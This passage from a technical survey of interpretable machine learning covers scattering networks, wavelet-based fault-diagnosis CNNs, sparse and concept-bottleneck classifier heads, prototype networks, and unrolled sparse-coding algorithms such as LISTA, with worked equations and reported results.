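Those distances also show why non-expansiveness is not enough. Sample by sample, the alternating signal is further from its own shifted copy than from a constant. A bound that depends on $\|x-y\|$ says little about small movements, because moving an image slightly can change many of its pixels a lot. Mallat therefore proves separate results for movement. Suppose a deformation moves the content of the image by $\tau(u)$ at each point $u$. Bruna and Mallat state the bound, for paths of length up to $m_{\max}$, as

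$$\|S_J(x_\tau)-S_Jx\|\le C\,m_{\max}\|x\|\left(2^{-J}\|\tau\|_\infty+\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty\right),$$

where $x_\tau$ is the deformed image, $\|\tau\|_\infty$ is the largest movement and $\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty$ measures how unevenly the image moves. They leave out a further term that is negligible when the deformation is smooth.

If the whole image moves by one pixel, every point shifts equally, so $\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty=0$. The bracket is then $1/8$ for an 8-pixel window and $1/16$ for a 16-pixel window, so features from a wider window depend less on position. A 2% stretch has $\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty=0.02$, however fine the detail in the image. Because no value is given for $C$ here, the bound shows how the change grows with the deformation but can't guarantee that a particular image will keep its label.

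The Fourier transform fails this test, even though shifts also leave the sizes of its coefficients unchanged. Mallat's example is a stretch that moves every frequency by a fixed percentage, such as 1%, which takes a wave with frequency 100 to 99 and one with frequency 10,000 to 9,900. The Fourier transform separates neighbouring frequencies equally finely at all frequencies, so a change of 100 can alter its output completely. Wavelets for high frequencies cover proportionally wider bands, so both waves move only a small way within their bands.

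Bruna and Mallat point out that full invariance to deformations would be a mistake, because gradual deformation can turn a handwritten 1 into a 7. A wider averaging window also discards information that may separate the classes. They chose the window width by testing on held-out training data, settling on 8 pixels for digits and the full image width for textures.

### Networks that constrain only the first layer

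Engineers who diagnose machine faults have used a weaker form of the same idea. They keep an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) but force the filters in its first layer to be wavelets or similar waves. Training can tune these waves but can't replace them with arbitrary shapes.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *WaveletKernelNet*, built such a network for vibration signals. With the Morlet wavelet, for instance, each filter in its first layer has the form

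$$\psi_{u,s}(t)=\frac{C}{\sqrt s}\,e^{-(t-u)^2/2s^2}\cos\!\left(5\,\frac{t-u}{s}\right),$$

and training sets only the scale $s$ and the shift $u$. Doubling $s$ doubles the length of the wave and halves its frequency, so anyone can read off from $s$ which frequencies the filter picks up. The ordinary CNN they compared it with needed 1,700 parameters for the 100 filters of its first layer, and WaveletKernelNet needs 200.

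They tested three wavelets against the ordinary CNN and against a network with sine waves in its first layer, on data from bearings, helical gears and the bevel gear of an aircraft engine. The Laplace wavelet, which starts abruptly and then dies away, did best every time.

| Test (accuracy, %) | Ordinary CNN | Sine waves | Laplace wavelet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing, 7 conditions | 89.59 | 86.72 | 99.91 |
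| Helical gear, 7 conditions | 83.45 | 77.21 | 97.59 |
| Bevel gear, 500 rpm, 4 conditions | 80.58 | 86.41 | 98.85 |
| Bevel gear, 2,000 rpm | 94.58 | 88.92 | 98.65 |
| Bevel gear, 3,900 rpm | 91.97 | 81.49 | 99.42 |

Li and colleagues explain this physically. A damaged bearing or gear tooth produces repeated knocks, and the Laplace wavelet is shaped like a knock, while a sine wave suits steady vibration. The sine network's results support this explanation. Its first layer is just as easy to describe, but the network did worse than the unconstrained CNN in four of the five tests, so whether a constraint helps depends on how well it matches the physics.

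The bearing score of 99.91% doesn't show how well the network would recognise a fault in another bearing. The team recorded two minutes of vibration for each condition, cut the recordings into short windows and divided the windows at random between training and testing, so the test windows came from the same recordings as the training windows.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *TFN*, objected that WaveletKernelNet's filters are real-valued, which makes their output depend on phase. If a stretch of signal of length $T$ contains a wave with amplitude $a$ and phase $\varphi$, a real filter tuned to that wave outputs

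$$\frac T2\,a\sin\varphi,$$

which is zero for some phases however strong the vibration is. TFN (Time-Frequency Network) gives each filter a real and an imaginary part, applies both and combines the results as

$$h=\sqrt{h_{\text{real}}^2+h_{\text{imag}}^2}=\frac T2\,a.$$

This is the filter-and-modulus step of scattering, except that training tunes the filters. In the simplest version, each filter has one trainable number, its frequency $f$ in cycles per sample. For a signal with 12,000 samples per second, $f=0.25$ means 3,000 cycles per second. Another version uses a *chirplet*, a wave whose frequency changes steadily, so each filter has a second trainable number, the rate of change.

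Chen and colleagues compared TFN with WaveletKernelNet, two other networks with wave-shaped first-layer filters, and a plain CNN with and without an extra first layer. On CWRU, a public bearing dataset with ten conditions, TFN's accuracy was close to 100% with 64 or more filters. TFN also had the best overall accuracy on a planetary gearbox, but the plain CNN reached 97.8%. The differences were larger for an aerospace bearing with added noise, where the plain CNN scored 87.3%, the best of the other wave-shaped networks 96.7% and the best TFN 98.3%. Adding an ordinary layer raised the plain CNN to about 93%, so roughly half of TFN's advantage over it could come from having one more layer. TFN was also slow to train, taking about 400 seconds with 128 filters, compared with 22 for the plain CNN.

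They considered earlier physical interpretations of the filters, including Li and colleagues', ambiguous and wanted a more objective method. They calculated how strongly each filter passes each frequency and averaged the curves over all the filters. In the CWRU data, most of the vibration energy lies in four frequency bands. After training, the average curve for the chirplet version of TFN had peaks in all four bands and nowhere else. The curve for the simplest version had those four peaks and two outside the bands.

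Such a curve is good evidence about what the later layers *can't* use, because a frequency that no filter passes never reaches them. A peak is weaker evidence that they use a frequency, because they may ignore what gets through, and a band with a lot of energy may not distinguish the faults. The version of TFN with Morlet wavelets also casts doubt on the link between matching the bands and diagnosing well. Its curve hardly changed in training and had one barely visible peak, yet it was the most accurate version when Chen and colleagues put each of three other CNNs behind the first layer, reaching 99.96% with a ResNet. The two experiments used different numbers of filters, so the comparison is only suggestive.

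### What the known features leave unexplained

In the first-layer designs, nearly everything after the first layer is an ordinary network. Only 200 of WaveletKernelNet's 45,301 parameters, under half of one percent, have a physical meaning. TFN's first layer feeds four learned convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. An engineer can find out that the network received energy at 3,000 cycles per second, but not how it turned that energy into the diagnosis "inner ring fault".

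A full scattering network fixes the entire feature extractor, but the classifier that uses the features is still trained. Bruna and Mallat's simpler classifier represents each class by its average feature vector and the main directions in which its members vary. It then picks the class whose average is closest to the image's features, ignoring differences along those directions. This rule is easy to state but harder to follow for a single digit, because with 40,000 training images each class had 140 directions, each mixing a large number of coefficients.

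The classifier also determines which measurements matter. For digits, the fixed filters produce 127 numbers per position, whether or not they are relevant. *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014) uses filters that respond to position and rotation in known ways, and explicitly leaves the final classifier, a support vector machine, to choose which of these differences to ignore. Knowing how a network computes a coefficient doesn't reveal whether the coefficient influenced a particular prediction.

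### When fixed features work and when they don't

Fixed features are most attractive when data are scarce, because they don't have to be learned. Bruna and Mallat compared scattering with a CNN that learned all its filters, using training sets of handwritten digits of different sizes. With 300 images, scattering and a simple classifier had an error rate of 4.7%, against 7.18% for the CNN. With 5,000 images, the rates were 1.03% and 1.52%, and with 10,000 they were nearly equal, at 0.88% and 0.85%. The fixed filters were still adequate at that point, since scattering with a more flexible classifier had an error rate of 0.43% on all 60,000 images, against 0.53% for the CNN.

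Known physics can help in the same way. On the CWRU data, with five training windows per condition, TFN reached nearly 75% accuracy, while the other networks stayed below 65%. Scattering also suits textures, because texture classes differ in the kind of statistics it estimates. With 46 training images for each of 61 materials, Bruna and Mallat got an error of 0.2% with scattering, compared with 1% with a Fourier spectrum.

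Scattering is designed to handle shifts, small deformations and random fluctuation, which account for most of the variation in digits and textures. Photographs of objects vary in many other ways. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020) reports that a linear classifier on fixed scattering features misclassifies 0.8% of digits and 27.7% of images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Scattering was still far better than raw pixels, which gave an error of 60.5% on the photographs.

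Fixed scattering loses more accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019) report top-five accuracy (the right class is among the model's five best guesses) of 65.3% for fixed scattering, 79.1% for AlexNet, an early deep CNN, and 94.1% for the much deeper ResNet-152. Even with this lower accuracy, scattering required a classifier with two hidden layers of 4,096 neurons, so the decision was opaque too. Zarka and colleagues attribute the gap to clutter and to variation in the structure of objects. No formula written in advance can identify which parts of a street scene are irrelevant to the label "bicycle", so the network has to learn this from labelled examples.

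Learning may be unnecessary in the earliest layers. *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (2013) found that two fixed layers gave similar accuracy on the Caltech photographs to two layers trained on ImageNet. Bruna and Mallat had suggested fixing the first two layers and learning the rest. *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018) develops this idea by training a CNN on top of scattering. However, a visual comparison with trained CNNs in *Visualizing and Improving Scattering Networks* (2017) suggests that the patterns scattering detects may be less useful for telling classes apart.

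Adding learned layers recovers the accuracy but makes the network somewhat less transparent. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three small learned layers between the scattering features and the classifier raised the ImageNet score by 14 points, to AlexNet's level, but nobody could explain mathematically what those layers did. The 2020 design by Zarka, Guth and Mallat is easier to analyse. Its learned layers mix the scattering coefficients at each position and then shrink small values towards zero, which reduces the variation within each class. It matches the accuracy of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each layer's purpose is clear, but the features are now learned mixtures of many coefficients, so the wavelet formulas alone no longer explain what they measure.

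## Transparent decisions from learned features

A scattering network computes known features, then passes them to a trained classifier that may be hard to follow. Other networks learn the whole feature extractor but keep the decision head simple enough to read. Some allow each class only a few features, some train the features to match named concepts, and some compare the image with parts of training images.

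### Sparse linear heads

A linear head gives class $c$ the score

$$y_c=\sum_j w_{cj}f_j+b_c,$$

where $f_j$ is the value of feature $j$. With the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, each class can have 2,048 terms. A sparse head leaves only a few of them.

Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, restrict the head further. Every weight is 0 or 1, there is no bias, and every class uses the same small number of features, usually five. To classify 200 bird species, QPM (Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model) keeps 50 of the 2,048 features. The score of a species is then a plain sum over its set $S_c$ of five features:

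$$y_c=\sum_{j\in S_c}f_j.$$

This makes classes easy to compare. Suppose two species share four features, and the first also uses feature 41 while the second uses feature 27. The shared features cancel, so the difference between the scores is $f_{41}-f_{27}$ for every image. In a model that Norrenbrock and colleagues trained on more general photographs, the Rottweiler and the Doberman differ only in what their heads look like.

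QPM's limit of 50 features in total matters as much as its limit of five per class. With many features, a network can give each class its own, and the explanation becomes "this is a cardinal because the cardinal feature is active". PIP-Net, an earlier sparse model, uses 731 features for the 200 species and connects many of them to one or very few classes. The sparse heads of Wong and colleagues use 809, even when set to five features per class. In QPM, each feature serves $200\times5/50=20$ species on average, which pushes it to respond to something they have in common.

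QPM starts from an ordinary trained network and chooses the features and their classes together, by maximising

$$\sum_{c,j}a_{cj}w_{cj}s_j-s^\top Rs+b^\top s.$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if the model keeps feature $j$, and $a_{cj}$ is the correlation between that feature and class $c$ in the training images. The matrix $R$ penalises keeping two similar features, and $b$ favours features that respond to a small area of the image. No two classes may have the same five features. QPM then freezes the head and trains the extractor further, so the features change to suit the classes that depend on them. The head stays readable throughout, but someone has to look at where feature 41 is active in several images to learn that it responds to heads.

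Barberan, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2021), in *NeuroView*, took the opposite approach and connected every unit in every layer directly to one very wide linear head. Accuracy changed little. In classifying ten kinds of scene, their version of ResNet-18 scored 93.1% against 93.7% for the original, and their version of VGG11, another image classifier, scored 94.0% against 92.9%. After labelling the units with a post-hoc tool, they found that chequered textures counted most in favour of "ballroom" and sky counted most against it.

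These weights are hard to interpret because an early unit also affects the later units that feed the same head. Suppose an early unit has weight $-1$, a later unit has weight $+1$, and the later unit's value is three times the early one's. Raising the early unit by 1 then changes the score by $-1+3=2$, so the unit makes the class more likely despite its negative weight.

### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck, like the one Schwartz and colleagues adapted for birds, the features have names before training. The extractor outputs concept scores $\hat c=\phi(x)$, and the head computes $\hat y=g(\hat c)$ from those scores alone. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) traces the idea to attribute-based classifiers from 2009, which needed concept labels for every training image. Ordinary deep networks soon became more accurate than these classifiers.

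Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the design with deep extractors and compared three ways to train it. In *independent* training, the extractor learns to predict the concepts while the head learns to predict the label from the true concepts. *Sequential* training instead teaches the head from the extractor's predictions. *Joint* training adjusts both at once to minimise

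$$L_Y\bigl(g(\phi(x)),y\bigr)+\lambda\sum_jL_j\bigl(\phi_j(x),c_j\bigr),$$

where $L_Y$ measures the error in the label, $L_j$ the error in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

They tested the three versions on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts for wing colour, beak shape and so on.

| Model | Species error (%) | Concept error (%) |
|---|---|---|
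| Independent bottleneck | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5 | 9.3 |

The ordinary network doesn't predict concepts, so Koh and colleagues measured its concept error by training linear classifiers on its features. With an error of 3.1%, the joint model gets three or four of the 112 concepts wrong in an average photograph.

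In grading arthritis from knee x-rays, the joint bottleneck model had a typical error of 0.418, slightly lower than the ordinary network's 0.441. Radiologists assign the grade using the same concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joints, so the concepts contain most of the information the task needs. By contrast, the 112 bird attributes may leave out details that an ordinary network can use.

People can also edit the concept scores. If the model mistakes a smudge on an x-ray for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct the bone spur score and the head will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, which raised accuracy well above that of the ordinary network. They stress that an edit shows how the model depends on a concept, but not that the concept causes the disease.

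The bird head is a single linear layer, but with 112 concepts and 200 species it has 22,400 weights. Norrenbrock and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about whether a head this dense is interpretable. The other practical obstacle has been labelling each image with concepts. According to *CHOQOLATE*, newer bottlenecks avoid this by using models trained on pairs of images and text. The meaning of a concept then depends on a second opaque network.

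Even with human labels, a low concept error can be weak evidence that an extractor detects the concepts in the image. The bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird its species' majority label for each attribute. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow received that label, even if its wings were out of sight. An extractor could therefore score perfectly by recognising the species and outputting its usual attributes, without detecting the wings.

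In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) used post-hoc methods to check what the concept predictions depend on. The concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, so Margeloiu questioned the joint training that Koh and colleagues had favoured. Post-hoc methods can also mislead, but this result is consistent with what the training labels allow.

### Two encoders behind one head

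A small example shows how much a readable head can miss. Suppose a head for "gull" receives two concept scores, "webbed feet" and "curved beak", and has weights $(2,-1)$. A photograph of a gull by the sea gets scores of $(0.9,0.2)$, so the output is

$$2(0.9)-0.2=1.6.$$

Two extractors, or encoders, can give the same scores on every familiar photograph even though one responds to the bird's feet and the other to water, which is nearly always present when the feet are webbed. The explanation is then the same for both models, that webbed feet added 1.8 and the curved beak subtracted 0.2.

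Then someone photographs a gull in a car park. The first encoder still gives $(0.9,0.2)$ and the output stays at 1.6. The second gives $(0.1,0.2)$, and the output falls to

$$2(0.1)-0.2=0.$$

The two models have the same head, so inspecting its weights could not have revealed the difference in advance. The concept errors would not have revealed it either if the test photographs came from the same beaches. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model relying on spurious correlations can still have high concept accuracy on a skewed test set.

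Named concepts help people correct an error once it appears. Someone who sees "webbed feet: 0.1" next to a picture of webbed feet knows which part failed, and can set the score to 0.9 and restore the output to 1.6. With anonymous features, they would know only that feature 1 was low. To find the error earlier, developers need photographs of birds against backgrounds where they don't usually appear. Koh and colleagues report that bottlenecks can be more robust than ordinary networks to changes in the inputs, if they learn the right concepts.

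Translating the head's decision back into pixels might also expose the second encoder. In *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks*, Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019) built a classifier with an invertible feature extractor $T$ and a linear head. For an image with features $t$, they found the nearest point $t_p$ where the head gives its two most likely classes equal scores. They then compared the original image with $T^{-1}(t_p)$, the image with those features.

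When a handwritten 8 was moved to the boundary with 3, its left half faded. A 7 gained a line at the bottom as it approached 2. A bird classifier of this kind might show the water fading while the feet stayed the same. That would strongly suggest that the classifier relies on the water rather than the feet, but people would have to look for such changes one photograph at a time.

### Concept leakage

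Concept scores can also carry information that their names don't mention, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose two species both have red wings, and "red wings" is the only concept. The true concept is 1 for both, so a head that receives true concepts can't tell them apart. But an encoder could output 0.95 for the first species and 0.75 for the second. Both scores correctly say that the wings are red, and a head that computes

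$$10(\hat c-0.85)$$

gives $+1$ for the first species and $-1$ for the second. The explanation would say that the model chose between the species by their red wings, although they have the same wings. The difference between 0.95 and 0.75 is a code for something else, perhaps the shape of the tail.

Joint training can encourage such codes, because changing a score in this way lowers the label error and barely raises the concept error. For the birds, Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to only 0.01. In independent training, the head can't learn a code because it sees only true concepts of 0 or 1. The joint model's species error was 4.1 percentage points lower than the independent model's, and Koh and colleagues explain that joint training may modify the concepts to improve the final prediction. Leakage could account for part of that gain, and so could better concept predictions, since the joint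 model also had the lowest concept error. The comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model as a repair. An ordinary bottleneck predicts each concept $c_j$ from one internal value $z_j$. The minimal version also predicts $z_j$ from $c_j$. In the red-wing example, the concept is 1 for both species, so if they are equally common, the best prediction of $z$ is the average, 0.85, which is off by 0.1 for each. Penalising that error pushes the two species' values together, so $z$ no longer encodes the species.

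The repair might not remove the water detector. If water is present in the training photographs exactly when the feet are webbed, the concept "webbed feet" predicts the detector's output perfectly, leaving no error to penalise. The second encoder's score then has no leakage, because it contains no extra information, even though the encoder computes it from the water instead of the feet.

### Prototype networks

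A prototype network explains its decision by comparison with examples. ProtoPNet (2019), the best-known design, learns a set of *prototypes*, each representing a part of some training image, such as the wing of a particular bird. In outline, a network of this kind computes

$$s_k(x)=\max_u\operatorname{sim}(z_u(x),p_k),\qquad y_c=\sum_kw_{ck}s_k(x),$$

where $z_u(x)$ is the list of features at position $u$ in the image and $p_k$ is a prototype. The score $s_k$ is high if any part of the image resembles the prototype, and the head adds up these scores. A user can then read that a test image is probably a cardinal because this patch looks like that cardinal's wing. No one has to label concepts.

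In these explanations, one patch "looks like" another if the network computes similar lists of features for them, but the two may not look alike to a person. Norrenbrock and colleagues cite experiments by Kim and colleagues (2022) and by Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) in which the similarity these networks compute differed from the similarity people see. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme test by Baniecki and Biecek (2025), who showed that a prototype network can learn to represent birds using only prototypes taken from cars. Its head would be as easy to read as before, but its explanations would not help a person identify birds.

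The location of the match can be misleading too. ProtoPNet computes similarity on a coarse grid of features, then stretches the result to the size of the image to show which part matched. On a 7 by 7 grid over a 224-pixel image, each cell appears as a 32-pixel square, but after many convolutions its features can depend on a much larger area. The score for a highlighted wing may therefore come from something outside the highlighted square. *SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark for this problem and an earlier proof that deep convolutional extractors can't guarantee that positions in the grid correspond to positions in the image.

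SIC, their alternative, compares whole images instead of parts. For each class, it keeps the feature vectors of a few typical training images, called support vectors, and computes the score

$$\mu_c=b+\sum_i\frac{\operatorname{sim}(f^+,v_i^c)}{T},$$

where $f^+$ contains the features of the test image (made non-negative), $v_i^c$ is a support vector, and $b$ and $T$ are fixed numbers. To choose the support vectors, SIC groups the training images of a class by their features and takes the image nearest the centre of each group.

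An earlier method turned distances into probabilities that added up to 1 over all the support images. Wolf and colleagues object that this always makes some image appear similar. With two support images at squared distances of 100 and 101, for example, the nearer one gets a probability of 73%, even though both are very far away. SIC adds up the similarities without normalizing them, so all of them can be low.

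SIC also builds its extractor from *B-cos* layers. An ordinary weighted sum, with weights of length 1, equals $\|x\|\cos(x,w)$. A B-cos layer computes

$$\|x\|\,|\cos(x,w)|^B\,\operatorname{sgn}(\cos(x,w)),$$

which weakens poor matches. With $B=2$, a cosine of 0.5 counts as only 0.25. For any one image, the whole extractor then acts as a single matrix multiplied by the pixels, so it is possible to calculate how much each pixel contributed to a score. Wolf and colleagues prove that these contributions satisfy six standard axioms, including that they add up to the score. They report accuracy competitive with ordinary networks on dog breeds, everyday objects and chest disease.

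This lets a user see which pixels made two images similar and check whether they cover the same part of the dog. Two images can still match for reasons that nobody would recognise, but such disagreements between the network's similarity and a person's should be easier to spot.

### Features with several meanings

Anonymous features are also harder to interpret if they are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one of QPM's bird features is active for both white seabirds and sparrows. A person who looked only at the seabirds might name it "white plumage" and then be puzzled to find it in the explanation for a sparrow.

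The sparse head helps create these features. Training rewards a feature for being active whenever the image shows any of its assigned classes, so a feature shared by gulls and sparrows can meet the objective by detecting a gull property *or* a sparrow property. On ImageNet, where 50 features serve 1,000 classes, each feature is assigned to 100 classes on average. Norrenbrock and colleagues concede that no person could name one concept equally important to all of them.

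In most networks, polysemantic features occur together with *superposition*, in which the network stores a concept as a combination of many neurons that also help represent other concepts. Norrenbrock and colleagues argue that QPM's sparse head of zeros and ones prevents superposition in the final features. QPM therefore let them study polysemantic features without superposition, and they built MonoQPM to split each of these features into single-meaning concepts without retraining the network.

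For each feature, MonoQPM collects the correctly classified training images from that feature's classes and records how often each unit in the earlier layers was active in each image. Two standard methods reduce this record to a single number per image. The first keeps the directions with the most variation, and the second finds the direction that best separates the classes. The numbers should form one cluster if the feature detects one thing, and two if it detects two unrelated things.

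To count the clusters, MonoQPM fits $m$ bell curves to the numbers and chooses the $m$ that minimises the Bayesian Information Criterion,

$$(3m-1)\ln n-2\ln\hat L(m),$$

where $n$ is the number of images and $\hat L(m)$ measures how well the curves fit. The first term stops the method from adding clusters that barely improve the fit. Each cluster becomes a concept, and a class belongs to every concept that a large enough share of its images fall into. In the seabird and sparrow feature, gulls belong only to the first concept and sparrows only to the second. The parakeet auklet belongs to both, with average probabilities of 66% and 34%.

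MonoQPM then determines which concept is present in a new image. Suppose the feature has value 4, and QPM's total scores, which include the 4, are 9 for a gull and 5 for a sparrow. The gull has the highest score among the classes that share the feature, so MonoQPM treats the seabird concept as present and leaves the gull's score at 9. For the sparrow, it replaces the 4 with the feature's usual value when inactive, say 0, which lowers the sparrow's score to 1. The class with the highest score always keeps its points, so MonoQPM makes the same top prediction as QPM.

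### Measuring the split

Because the top prediction can't change, Norrenbrock and colleagues measured the effect on the other classes. They used *conformal prediction*, which outputs a set of labels instead of one and guarantees that the set contains the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A good model can reach that rate with small sets. The guarantee holds only if new images resemble those used to calibrate the method, so it would not cover images of gulls in car parks.

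Their main measure, *fuzziness*, is roughly the number of wrong labels in the set, averaged over all possible rates. They calculated it for two ways of building the sets, APS and THR. APS is more sensitive to small false scores on unlikely classes, where polysemantic features should do most harm. The table gives their results for birds with a ResNet-50. Log loss is lower when the model gives the right species a higher probability, and attribute similarity measures how much classes that share a concept also share human-labelled attributes.

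| Model | Log loss | THR fuzziness | APS fuzziness | Attribute similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.53 | 0.65 | 2.05 | – |
| QPM | 0.69 | 1.18 | 2.75 | 0.64 |
| Simple split, 2 concepts per feature | 0.72 | 1.13 | 2.00 | 0.70 |
| Simple split, 3 concepts per feature | 0.78 | 1.25 | 1.98 | 0.73 |
| MonoQPM, 2.58 concepts per feature | 0.69 | 1.03 | 1.97 | 0.70 |

The readable head lowers the probability given to the right species. QPM's log loss of 0.69 means that this probability is typically about 50%, compared with 59% for the ordinary network. MonoQPM doesn't reverse this drop, but it reduces APS fuzziness by 28%, to slightly less than the ordinary network's. On ImageNet, it found 4.93 concepts per feature and reduced APS fuzziness from 20.46 to 16.45, still about three times the ordinary network's 5.49. MonoQPM's prediction sets were 66% as large as QPM's when both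 contained the right label 88% of the time.

The simple splits group classes that had similar weights in the original network's head, without using information from inside the extractor. They still achieved almost all of the reduction in APS fuzziness for the birds. MonoQPM's advantage is that it also improved THR fuzziness without raising log loss, whereas the simple splits raised log loss. There is therefore good evidence that separating unlike classes helps, but weaker evidence that MonoQPM's clusters are the concepts the network uses.

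Norrenbrock and colleagues also trained QPM on a mixture of birds and cars, which share almost nothing except colour. QPM often used the same feature for both. In all three convolutional networks they tried, MonoQPM separated the birds from the cars in every such feature, without information about which dataset an image came from. The simple splits came close on the ResNet-50, with similarity scores of 0.93 and 0.96 against MonoQPM's 1.00.

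Splits among birds are harder to judge. MonoQPM divided one feature into white water birds and birds resembling flycatchers. On visual inspection, the feature could be responding to something different in each group, or to the eye, which all the birds have. Norrenbrock and colleagues consider visual inspection insufficient here because people don't know which concepts the network uses. They prefer to check whether a split improves the predictions, but a split can do that without yielding a concept people can name.

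MonoQPM is also less reliable on other kinds of network. On a Swin Transformer, which doesn't use ReLU, APS fuzziness improved from 1.56 to 1.38, but log loss rose from 0.81 to 0.87 and THR fuzziness rose slightly. This is probably because MonoQPM relies on whether each ReLU unit is on or off.

The split makes the decision more informative. The explanation for a gull can refer to a concept that gulls share with other white seabirds, and show examples of it, rather than refer to a feature that gulls share with sparrows. However, the concepts have no names, and the computation that produces them from pixels is as opaque as in QPM.

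Using these concepts to explain a single prediction is also a problem, because MonoQPM infers which concept is present from the class scores QPM has already computed. If QPM misclassifies a sparrow as a gull, MonoQPM will report that the seabird concept was present in every split feature that made this distinction, even if the units inside the network behaved as they usually do for sparrows. The reported concept is a consequence of the predicted label, so it can't serve as independent evidence for that label. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that future versions could choose the concept from the network's internal activity instead, which would at least allow the explanation to contradict the prediction.

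## Transparent operators from unrolled algorithms

Sparse heads and named concepts make a decision readable, but the layers that compute the features stay opaque. One way to give those layers a meaning is to build them from an algorithm people already understand. Many algorithms repeat a single step to improve an estimate of the answer. *Deep unfolding*, or unrolling, turns each repetition into one layer of a network, fixes the number of layers and trains some of their parameters. *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010) introduced the idea for sparse coding, which has since become the most studied case of unrolling.

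### The problem and the algorithm

Suppose $y$ is a recording of a chord, and each column of a matrix $A$, the *dictionary*, is the sound of one note. Sparse coding looks for a list of loudnesses $x$ such that $Ax$ is close to $y$ and most entries of $x$ are zero. If the dictionary has more columns than $y$ has entries, many different lists can reproduce the recording exactly, and the preference for zeros picks out a simple one. The usual formulation, the Lasso, minimises

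$$F(x)=\tfrac12\|y-Ax\|^2+\lambda\|x\|_1,$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer notes and a less accurate copy. Engineers use similar formulations to sharpen images and to reconstruct MRI scans from fewer measurements.

The first term is smooth, so its gradient $A^\top(Ax-y)$ shows how to change $x$ to reduce the error. The second term has a corner at zero, where it has no gradient. Algorithms can handle such a term $\phi$ with its *proximal operator*,

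$$\operatorname{prox}_\phi(v)=\arg\min_z\ \tfrac12\|z-v\|^2+\phi(z),$$

which finds a point that makes $\phi$ small but stays near $v$. For $\phi(z)=\tau\|z\|_1$, each entry is a separate problem. If the best $z$ is positive, setting the slope $z-v+\tau$ to zero gives $z=v-\tau$, which is positive only when $v>\tau$. Negative values work the same way, and anything between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ goes to zero. The result is the *soft threshold*

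$$S_\tau(v)=\operatorname{sign}(v)\max(|v|-\tau,0).$$

With $\tau=0.1$, it turns 0.5 into 0.4, $-0.5$ into $-0.4$ and 0.05 into 0.

ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, takes a gradient step on the first term and then applies the proximal operator of the second:

$$x\leftarrow S_{\lambda t}\bigl(x+tA^\top(y-Ax)\bigr).$$

Here $y-Ax$ is the part of the recording that the current estimate does not account for. Multiplying by $A^\top$ compares this remainder with every note, the step size $t$ sets how far to move the estimate, and the threshold removes notes whose coefficients are too small.

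*Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (Ablin, Moreau and colleagues, 2019) explains why the step works. With $t=1/L$, where $L$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A^\top A$, each step exactly minimises a simpler function that is never below $F$ and equals it at the current estimate, so the step can't increase $F$. But progress can be slow, since in general the gap between $F$ and its minimum shrinks only in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ steps.

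### From a step to a layer

Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$x_{k+1}=S_\theta(W_1y+W_2x_k),\qquad W_1=tA^\top,\quad W_2=I-tA^\top A,\quad\theta=\lambda t.$$

This has the form of a network layer, but unlike in the digit classifier, the input $y$ enters every layer and the activation function is a soft threshold instead of a ReLU. The change of activation function is small, because $S_\theta(v)=\operatorname{ReLU}(v-\theta)-\operatorname{ReLU}(-v-\theta)$.

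The term $W_1y$ measures how well each note matches the recording. The entry of $W_2$ that links two different notes is $-t$ times their similarity, so a loud note reduces the estimate for notes that sound like it. Without this reduction, one loud C could make several neighbouring notes appear to be present. *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Deep Unfolding Network for Block-Sparse Signal Recovery* (2021) calls $W_2$ the "mutual inhibition matrix".

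Gregor and LeCun's network, LISTA (learned ISTA), keeps this form for a fixed number of layers but learns $W_1$, $W_2$ and $\theta$ from training examples that pair each $y$ with a target $x$. The true $x$ is available in simulations but usually not in real sparse coding, so there the target comes from a slower conventional solver, as *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) explains.

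With the ISTA values above, a ten-layer LISTA network gives exactly the same output as ten steps of ISTA. Training can improve on this because ISTA's settings have to work for any signal, while the trained network only has to be accurate after ten layers on signals like those in the training set.

### An example with single numbers

The scalar case is small enough to follow by hand. Let $A=1$, $y=1$, $\lambda=0.2$ and $t=0.5$. The ISTA step is then

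$$x\leftarrow S_{0.1}(0.5x+0.5).$$

Starting from 0, the first four estimates are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75. Each step halves the distance to the exact solution, $S_{0.2}(1)=0.8$.

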